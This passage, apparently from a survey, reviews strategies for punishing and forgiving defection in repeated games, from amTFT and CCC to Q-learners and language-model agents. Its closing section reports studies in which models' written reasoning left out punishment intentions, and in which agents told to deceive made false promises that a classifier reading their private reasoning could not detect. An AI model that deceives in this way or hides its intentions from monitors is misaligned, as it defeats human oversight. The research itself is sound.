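2. When the partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, amTFT simulates many continuations of the game. In half of them the partner makes its actual move, and in the other half it makes the cooperative one. Both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average payoff is its estimated gain from the move.
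3. It adds this gain to a running total, the debit.
4. If the debit exceeds a threshold T, amTFT plays the defecting policy for k moves. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the debit times a multiplier greater than 1. It then resets the debit to zero and cooperates again.

amTFT responds to the partner's gain, whereas MEGA's leaders respond to their own loss. amTFT would therefore not punish a spiteful move that hurt both players, but it would punish a selfish move that did it no harm. If the partner cooperates in a different but equally good way, the debit stays near zero.

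Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with perfect estimates and no threshold, a partner does best by cooperating if permanent defection would lower its total payoff by more than its largest gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a discount factor above 1/2, the same as a threat to defect forever requires. But the actual punishment lasts only two rounds when the multiplier is between 1 and 2 and there is no discounting.

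Real estimates contain errors, so the threshold has to allow for them. If amTFT overestimates the gain from harmless moves by an average of 0.01, a threshold of 1 leads to a false alarm after about 100 such moves. Doubling the threshold halves the number of false alarms but also doubles what a partner can gain before amTFT responds. Raising the multiplier deters deliberate defection more strongly but makes every false alarm more harmful.

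One of the test games was Coins, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid of 25 squares. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of Grim that defected for the rest of the game as soon as the partner made a move its own cooperative policy would not have made. The average total payoffs in Coins were:

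| Strategy | Paired with a copy | Paired with a defector | Payoff of a cooperating partner | Payoff of a defecting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Two Grim agents did no better together than two defectors. Grim treated fully cooperative partners as defectors, because separately trained agents cooperate in slightly different ways. amTFT avoided nearly all of this loss by judging moves by their value. It still lost 14 points to a defector because it returned to cooperation after each punishment.

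In another test, a new selfish learner trained against a fixed partner in Coins. It learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but to cooperate when its partner used amTFT. A similar test in a version of the video game Pong failed because training was unstable. The networks are small by today's standards, so the experiments are weak evidence of what current learners would do, but the comparison with Grim does not depend on how skilled the networks are.

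However, amTFT has no rule for recognizing justified punishment. If one of two amTFT players punishes because of a false alarm, the other sees only a series of selfish moves and may punish in turn. The first player ignores its partner's moves while it is punishing, but if the partner is still retaliating when the punishment ends, the debit starts rising again.

### Judging only by rewards

Simulating the game after every unexpected move is expensive, and it is impossible if a player cannot see what the other does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a much simpler rule, CCC. The agent looks only at its own average payoff since the start of the game. It cooperates while this average is above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold is

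(1 − β) × (payoff if both cooperate) + β × (payoff if only the agent cooperates)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a β of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that a partner that always cooperates eventually gets the full payoff for mutual cooperation. A partner that pushes the agent's average permanently below the threshold gets no more than it would from mutual defection. A cleverer partner can keep that average just above the threshold. If it defects in slightly less than 10% of rounds, it earns almost 3.2 per round while the agent earns just over 2.7. The rule can therefore always be exploited, but β limits the loss.

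The rule also makes the effect of a mistake depend on when it happens. Suppose two CCC players use the threshold of 2.7 and one of them defects by mistake:

| Round of the mistake | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | One retaliation, then both defect forever |
| 3 to 10 | One retaliation, then both cooperate |
| 11 or later | No retaliation |

A mistake in the first two rounds ends cooperation for good, because both players' average payoffs are still below 2.7 after the retaliation, and mutual defection lowers them further. Later in the game, a history of cooperation protects the players. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a CCC player would overlook 11 defections in a row. These figures follow from the simple rule. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer used simulated play to adjust the threshold at each point in the game, with an allowance for bad luck. This reduces early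 false alarms. A partner can also speed up reconciliation by giving the agent extra payoff, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologizing with flowers.

They tested the rule, CCC, in a fishing game with players on opposite sides of a lake. Fish start out young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so players cooperate by leaving young fish for the other player to catch once they mature. Neither player can see whether the other does this. CCC cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

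In Pong, where both players' moves are visible, they compared CCC with amTFT. When a player scored, that player gained 1 point and the other lost 2, so the best joint result was for nobody to score. In a risky version, the other player lost 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise lost nothing. The average loss was the same, but single outcomes revealed much less about the partner's behaviour.

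| Game and strategy | Payoff with a copy | Payoff against a defector, relative to mutual defection | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong, amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT on all three measures. In the risky version, 1,000 moves were too few for CCC to tell a defector from bad luck, and its partners did better by defecting. amTFT, which is more sensitive to defection, still deterred it, but pairs of amTFT players did badly, averaging −3.6, compared with −0.7 for two unconditional cooperators and −5.8 for two defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer do not explain this loss. One would expect it if noisy estimates caused false alarms and the players then punished each other's punishments.

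### Partners that are still learning

Both methods assume that a cooperative partner already knows how to cooperate. A partner that is still learning will make moves that look selfish, either out of ignorance or to explore. Clifton and Riché therefore designed L-TFT to punish departures from a cooperative way of learning rather than from a fixed policy.

L-TFT keeps two models of its partner. The first assumes that the partner is learning to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs and explores less over time, starting from an unknown level. The second learns to predict the partner's actions without assuming anything about the partner's aims. After each episode, L-TFT compares how well the two models fit the partner's recent actions, resampling the data to allow for chance and averaging the result with those of previous episodes. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, L-TFT spends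 the next episode minimizing the partner's payoff.

This test can also mistake a harmless move for a deviation. In Coins, several paths to a coin are often equally short. The cooperative model might give one of them a very slightly higher estimated value and, with little exploration assumed, predict that path with near certainty. A partner that took another path would look like a defector. Clifton and Riché prevented this by treating actions as equally good if their estimated values differed by less than a fixed margin.

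L-TFT also addresses retaliation against punishment. An agent announces when it is punishing, and the other agent then neither punishes back nor uses what it observes during the punishment as evidence. The rule about justified punishment in SPaM serves the same purpose. L-TFT's approach relies on honest announcements, because an agent could escape retaliation by announcing a punishment whenever it wanted to defect.

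Over ten runs in each game, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both Coins and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against an ordinary selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing and received a low payoff itself as a result. In the last ten episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, every combination of L-TFT and exploiter earned within 0.03 of the payoff for mutual cooperation.

A more restrictive solution is to agree on when to explore. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) gave agents a shared sequence of random numbers so that they all explored at the same times, when nobody punished unusual moves. At other times, the agents punished a deviation for just enough rounds to cancel the deviator's gain, much like Godfather++. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a deviator gains 1 and then loses 1 per round of punishment, so a single round leaves it exactly even, with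 no reason to stop deviating. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round made the method noticeably more robust against selfish learners.

### Enforcing a payoff relation

A leader can avoid judging individual moves if it can keep the players' overall payoffs in a fixed relation, as some generous strategies do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to games with changing states.

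Suppose the leader wants equal payoffs. Let Φ be its payoff minus the follower's after a single move. Equal long-run payoffs are guaranteed if the leader can find a function ψ of the state and its own action such that, whatever the follower does,

Φ = ψ(now) − γ × (expected ψ at the next move) − (1 − γ) × (expected ψ at the first move)

The leader's next action thus makes up for the current gap. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, each act of cooperation by the follower moves the gap by 4 in the leader's favour. The leader can move it back by 4 by cooperating in the next round, as tit-for-tat does. In a stochastic game, the leader may be unable to make up the gap in the next state, but ψ can carry it forward over several moves.

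McAvoy and colleagues approximated a solution to this equation by representing the leader's policy and ψ with neural networks and adjusting both after each move to bring the two sides closer together. After playing 100 random opponents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the leader had learned something close to tit-for-tat. It also learned to enforce nearly equal payoffs in a simplified, two-state version of Coins.

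In a harder test, each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by several moves that paid nothing. The leader, playing against a selfish learner, remembered only the previous move, but it could carry information forward through its choices in these empty moves. Averaged over 100 runs, payoffs rose slowly because some learners soon cooperated while others made little progress. In the unsuccessful runs that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the leader had already made cooperation the learner's best choice, but the learner had not found it.

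Nakamura (2026) points out in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* that it is still largely unclear which stochastic games allow this kind of control. In *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*, Ueda (2026) gives an exact answer for a simpler type of strategy, which keeps a running total and always acts to push it back towards zero. If chance plays no part in the changes of state, this strategy works if and only if no opponent can trap the game in a cycle of states where the total keeps moving the wrong way.

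One of Ueda's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a good and a bad state. Any defection leads to the bad state, and only mutual cooperation leads back. A player can enforce equal average payoffs by defecting when it is behind and cooperating when it is ahead. But equal payoffs can still be low. Suppose two players both use this rule and cooperate when they are level. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the good state and 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 in the bad one, and A defects by mistake:

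| Round | State | Player A | Player B | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 |
| 2 | bad | cooperates | defects | 3 |
| 3 | bad | cooperates | defects | 1 |
| 4 | bad | cooperates | defects | −1 |
| 5 | bad | defects | cooperates | 1 |
| 6 | bad | cooperates | defects | −1 |

Each retaliation in the bad state changes the lead by 2, so the players can never get exactly level. They keep punishing each other and average a payoff of 1 per round instead of 3. If each player overlooked a deficit of up to 1, both would cooperate in round 4 and return to the good state. Average payoffs would still be equal in the long run, because an opponent could get slightly ahead but could not keep extending its lead.

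## Whether learning agents come to forgive on their own

A designer decided when each of the strategies described so far would forgive. Agents that learn to earn more can also come to forgive, but whether they do depends on which agents they learn with, and many settle on permanent defection instead.

### A population that learns generous tit-for-tat

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by Wolfe and Plotkin, studies a population of selfish learners. Each agent's strategy has two parts, its reciprocity p, which is the probability that it cooperates after its opponent cooperated, and its forgiveness q, which is the probability that it cooperates after its opponent defected. Tit-for-tat has p near 1 and q near 0, constant defection has both near 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p near 1 and q somewhere in between. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which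 has the same effect as a small error rate.

The main simulation had 2,500 agents. Cooperating costs an agent c = 0.5 and gives its opponent b = 1. In each step, every agent plays an infinitely repeated game against every other, and then moves its strategy in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest:

(p, q) ← (p, q) + η × (gradient of the agent's average payoff)

The learning rate η sets how far it moves. The agents do not anticipate how the others will change.

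An agent gains by raising its own p or its own q if and only if its opponent's degree of reciprocity, p − q, exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here. Selfish agents therefore become more forgiving when their opponents reciprocate strongly, because forgiving a defection brings back the opponent's cooperation.

Starting from random strategies, the population goes through these stages:

1. Forgiveness collapses. Random opponents do not reciprocate on average, so both p and q fall.
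2. All agents reach the lowest possible q, and for a while only p changes.
3. If enough highly reciprocal agents remain, the population moves towards tit-for-tat and then becomes more forgiving. Otherwise it ends in constant defection.
4. A cooperative population settles near q = 1/2.

The final value is 1 − c/b, the highest forgiveness rate at which a patient opponent gains nothing by defecting. In the simulation, some agents began to exploit the others as average forgiveness approached this limit. The others then became less forgiving, and nearly all the exploiters went back to full reciprocity.

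### Why unequal learning rates help

When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection with payoffs close to 0. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and earned almost 0.5 per round, close to the maximum payoff from mutual cooperation.

Fast learners lost both reciprocity and forgiveness in the early steps, so by the time the slow learners had changed much, most of their opponents were defecting. Against constant defectors, forgiveness lowers a player's payoff, but reciprocity barely affects it because there is hardly any cooperation to reciprocate. The gradient then lowers forgiveness (q) 999 times as fast as reciprocity (p). The slow learners therefore stopped forgiving but kept their reciprocity, which later made cooperation profitable for everyone else.

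Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed, but by then the remaining reciprocity had largely decided the outcome. A population that started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they made its rates equal and low, and one that started with equal rates still ended in defection when they made its rates unequal.

They proved a theorem about this stage. An opponent with degree of reciprocity s contributes

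(bs − c)(s + 1)

to a constant defector's incentive to raise p. With the values used here, a tit-for-tat player contributes about 1 and a constant defector contributes −0.5. If the average over the population is positive, every agent's reciprocity rises until all play tit-for-tat, provided that q is held at its minimum. In a population of only these two types, just over a third must play tit-for-tat.

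The condition that guarantees constant defection is stricter. It multiplies the contribution of each opponent with s above c/b by 1/(1 − 0.998s)², the largest weight it could have in any agent's gradient. If the average contribution is still negative, the whole population reaches constant defection in finitely many steps, whatever the learning rates. This factor is over 60,000 for a tit-for-tat player, so one such player among 2,500 agents is enough to rule out the guarantee. If some agents have s = 0.6 and the rest always defect, the guarantee holds as long as the first group makes up less than about a third of the population.

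In the simulations, neither population met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat when forgiveness first reached its minimum. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The population with unequal rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the evidence that it reaches generous tit-for-tat comes from simulation, not from the theorem.

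Cooperation was also fragile when learning rates were equal. When populations playing generous tit-for-tat were randomly disturbed, those with unequal rates recovered full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did. Small random changes to the agents' updates could also lead a population with equal rates to cooperate, but two such learners on their own still ended in mutual defection, so the population results are weak evidence about how a single pair would behave.

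### Q-learning compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. The study varied the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, and the discount factor, which for people was the probability that the game continued.

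In the main experiment, each learner remembered both players' last actions, which is more than Q1 does. Exploration faded during training, which normally ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds, without learning or exploration, and averaged 1,000 pairs per condition. For the human side, they ran four conditions with 240 participants and took the other eight from earlier experiments. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the Q-learners first:

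| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0, 8 | 0, 21 | 3, 45 |
| 0.75 | 0, 19 | 0, 60 | 31, 68 |
| 0.90 | 9, 36 | 39, 80 | 66, 89 |
| 0.95 | 38, 52 | 55, 83 | 60, 88 |

People cooperated more than the learning agents in all twelve conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The human figures include rounds in which people were still learning, whereas the agents had finished training.

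More exploration during training did not help consistently. With a discount factor of 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, it raised the learners' cooperation to about 85% and 91%, slightly above the human rates. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 40, it halved cooperation to about 20%.

### How the learners treated defection

In the most favourable conditions, between 83% and 95% of people used some version of tit-for-tat or Grim. With a discount factor of 0.95 and R = 40, an estimated 40% used lenient versions of tit-for-tat, which tolerate at least one defection before retaliating.

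The Q-learners almost never learned Grim in these pairings. With a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 48, 15% learned win-stay lose-shift, which repairs a single mistake after one round of mutual defection. But 56% learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 36.5 instead of 48. The strategy is also exploitable, since a constant defector would average 37.5 against it.

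This strategy can arise by coincidence. While two learners are stuck in mutual defection, their estimates for defecting may fall below their estimates for cooperating. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, each gets R and learns to cooperate after mutual defection, but neither has learned to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Keeping exploration at 5% or more made the pattern less common but did not eliminate it.

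Theory explains only some of these outcomes. A strategy pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy after any history, including one that contains mistakes. Among strategies that remember one round, constant defection always meets this condition. Grim and win-stay lose-shift can meet it, but two tit-for-tat players generally do not, and two win-shift lose-shift players never do. Kasberger and colleagues cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners can nevertheless converge to either win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift, depending partly on their initial estimates.

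For win-stay lose-shift, the discount factor must be at least

(T − R) / (R − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and P the payoff for mutual defection. This is about 0.09 for R = 48 and 0.67 for R = 40. For R = 32 it is above 1, so no discount factor is high enough: a defection gains 18, and the single round of punishment costs at most 7. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in that case too, but this calculation shows that it isn't. It also helps explain why 92% of the learners that explored most ended in constant defection at R = 32, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

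Whether the learners became unforgiving also depended on how they were paired. Learners with a single fixed partner hardly ever adopted permanent punishment. When ten learners changed partners after each game, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on Grim, which punishes defection permanently. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The groups also trained for longer, which may have contributed to the shift towards Grim.

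### Language models after a defection

Language models start with some knowledge of tit-for-tat because their training data includes discussions of it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven evolutionary tournaments, most of which also included ten classic strategies. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models received the history of each match and the probability that it would end after any round, and they wrote a short rationale for each of nearly 32,000 moves.

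The table shows how often each model cooperated after different kinds of defection, in matches that had a 0.1 probability of ending each round. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the average number of rounds until two copies of the model would cooperate again after one defects, assuming that only the previous round affects their choices.

| Model and tournament | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Rounds until both cooperate |
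|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with classic strategies | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with classic strategies | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% | 145 |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly language models | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 3 |

These matches lasted fewer than ten rounds on average. At the rates shown, only Claude 3 Haiku would usually restore cooperation before the match ended. The tournaments contained no accidental moves. The rates also combine all opponents, so a model whose rule stayed the same may look more forgiving in one tournament because its opponents behaved differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret differences in these rates between tournaments as adaptation, but the rates alone cannot establish this.

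Other early language models also varied in how forgiving they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 defected permanently after its opponent defected once, even if the opponent went back to cooperating. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving towards opponents that rarely defected.

### Newer models

Several studies have tested more recent models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A general tendency to cooperate does not show how a model reacts to defection, however. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured this directly for 25 models. Some of the cooperation rates were:

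| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the two Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders whose play is consistent with permanent retaliation. The rates do not distinguish these strategies, because tit-for-tat and Grim both defect immediately after an opponent's defection. They differ in what they do once the opponent has returned to cooperation, and the middle column mixes those rounds with rounds in which nobody had ever defected. The final round further complicates the comparison because the models knew when the game would end. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro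 never cooperated in that tenth round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time.

Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent permanent mutual defection. Such rates would do little in a ten-round game, because two generous tit-for-tat players with a forgiveness rate of 4.5% would make an average of 21 further defections after one mistake. The measured rates may understate the models' willingness to forgive, because they include play against opponents such as constant defectors, where forgiveness is useless. The rates also combine several kinds of cooperation game, and the most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

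In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested how mistakes affect pairs of language-model agents. Both agents were Gemma 3 12B, each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed, and games lasted 30 rounds. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. By round 20 they had settled into mutual defection for the rest of the game.

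In games without messages, an agent instructed only to maximize its payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time. When agents could send messages, it did so 22% of the time. In one such game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. If two agents each return 9% of the time and act independently, they will return in the same round less than 1% of the time. A message can therefore help by coordinating their return as well as by making each more willing to try.

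A model may also fail to recognize that its opponent is offering cooperation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports 50 games between tit-for-tat and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model saw the ten most recent rounds but not its opponent's strategy. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the final ten.

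Unlike Q0, the model had enough information to infer that its own defections caused the punishment. Returning to cooperation would also have raised its expected score. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so after mutual defection, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat was worth 0 + 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7, compared with 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 for continued defection. This model and Gemma 3 12B are much weaker than the best current models, which may not fail in the same way.

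### The reasons the models gave

The models' written rationales often mentioned retaliation, trust and the opponent's likely strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the rationales from their tournaments. After an opponent defected, GPT-4o mini retaliated 76.2% of the time when its rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reach their decisions by writing the rationales. But a tendency to retaliate could also shape both the rationale and the move, which would produce the same correlation.

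In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested the role of the text more directly by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and measuring what the model would do. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's choices worse, lowering its probability of choosing the best action from 0.71 at the start to 0.35 at the end. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong idea of its opponent, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier in the same reasoning.

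The written reasoning was also incomplete. In the same experiments, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words the model is inclined to produce. In about 71% of rounds, this method found words related to punishment that did not appear in the written reasoning.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments with messages between agents, among agents they had instructed to deceive. These agents planned to defect in most of the rounds in which they had promised to cooperate, but a classifier that read their private reasoning did no better than chance at telling the false promises from the sincere ones. A classifier using the model's internal activity separated them perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. An agent's explanation that it is punishing or ready to forgive a defection is therefore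 weak evidence of what it will do next.
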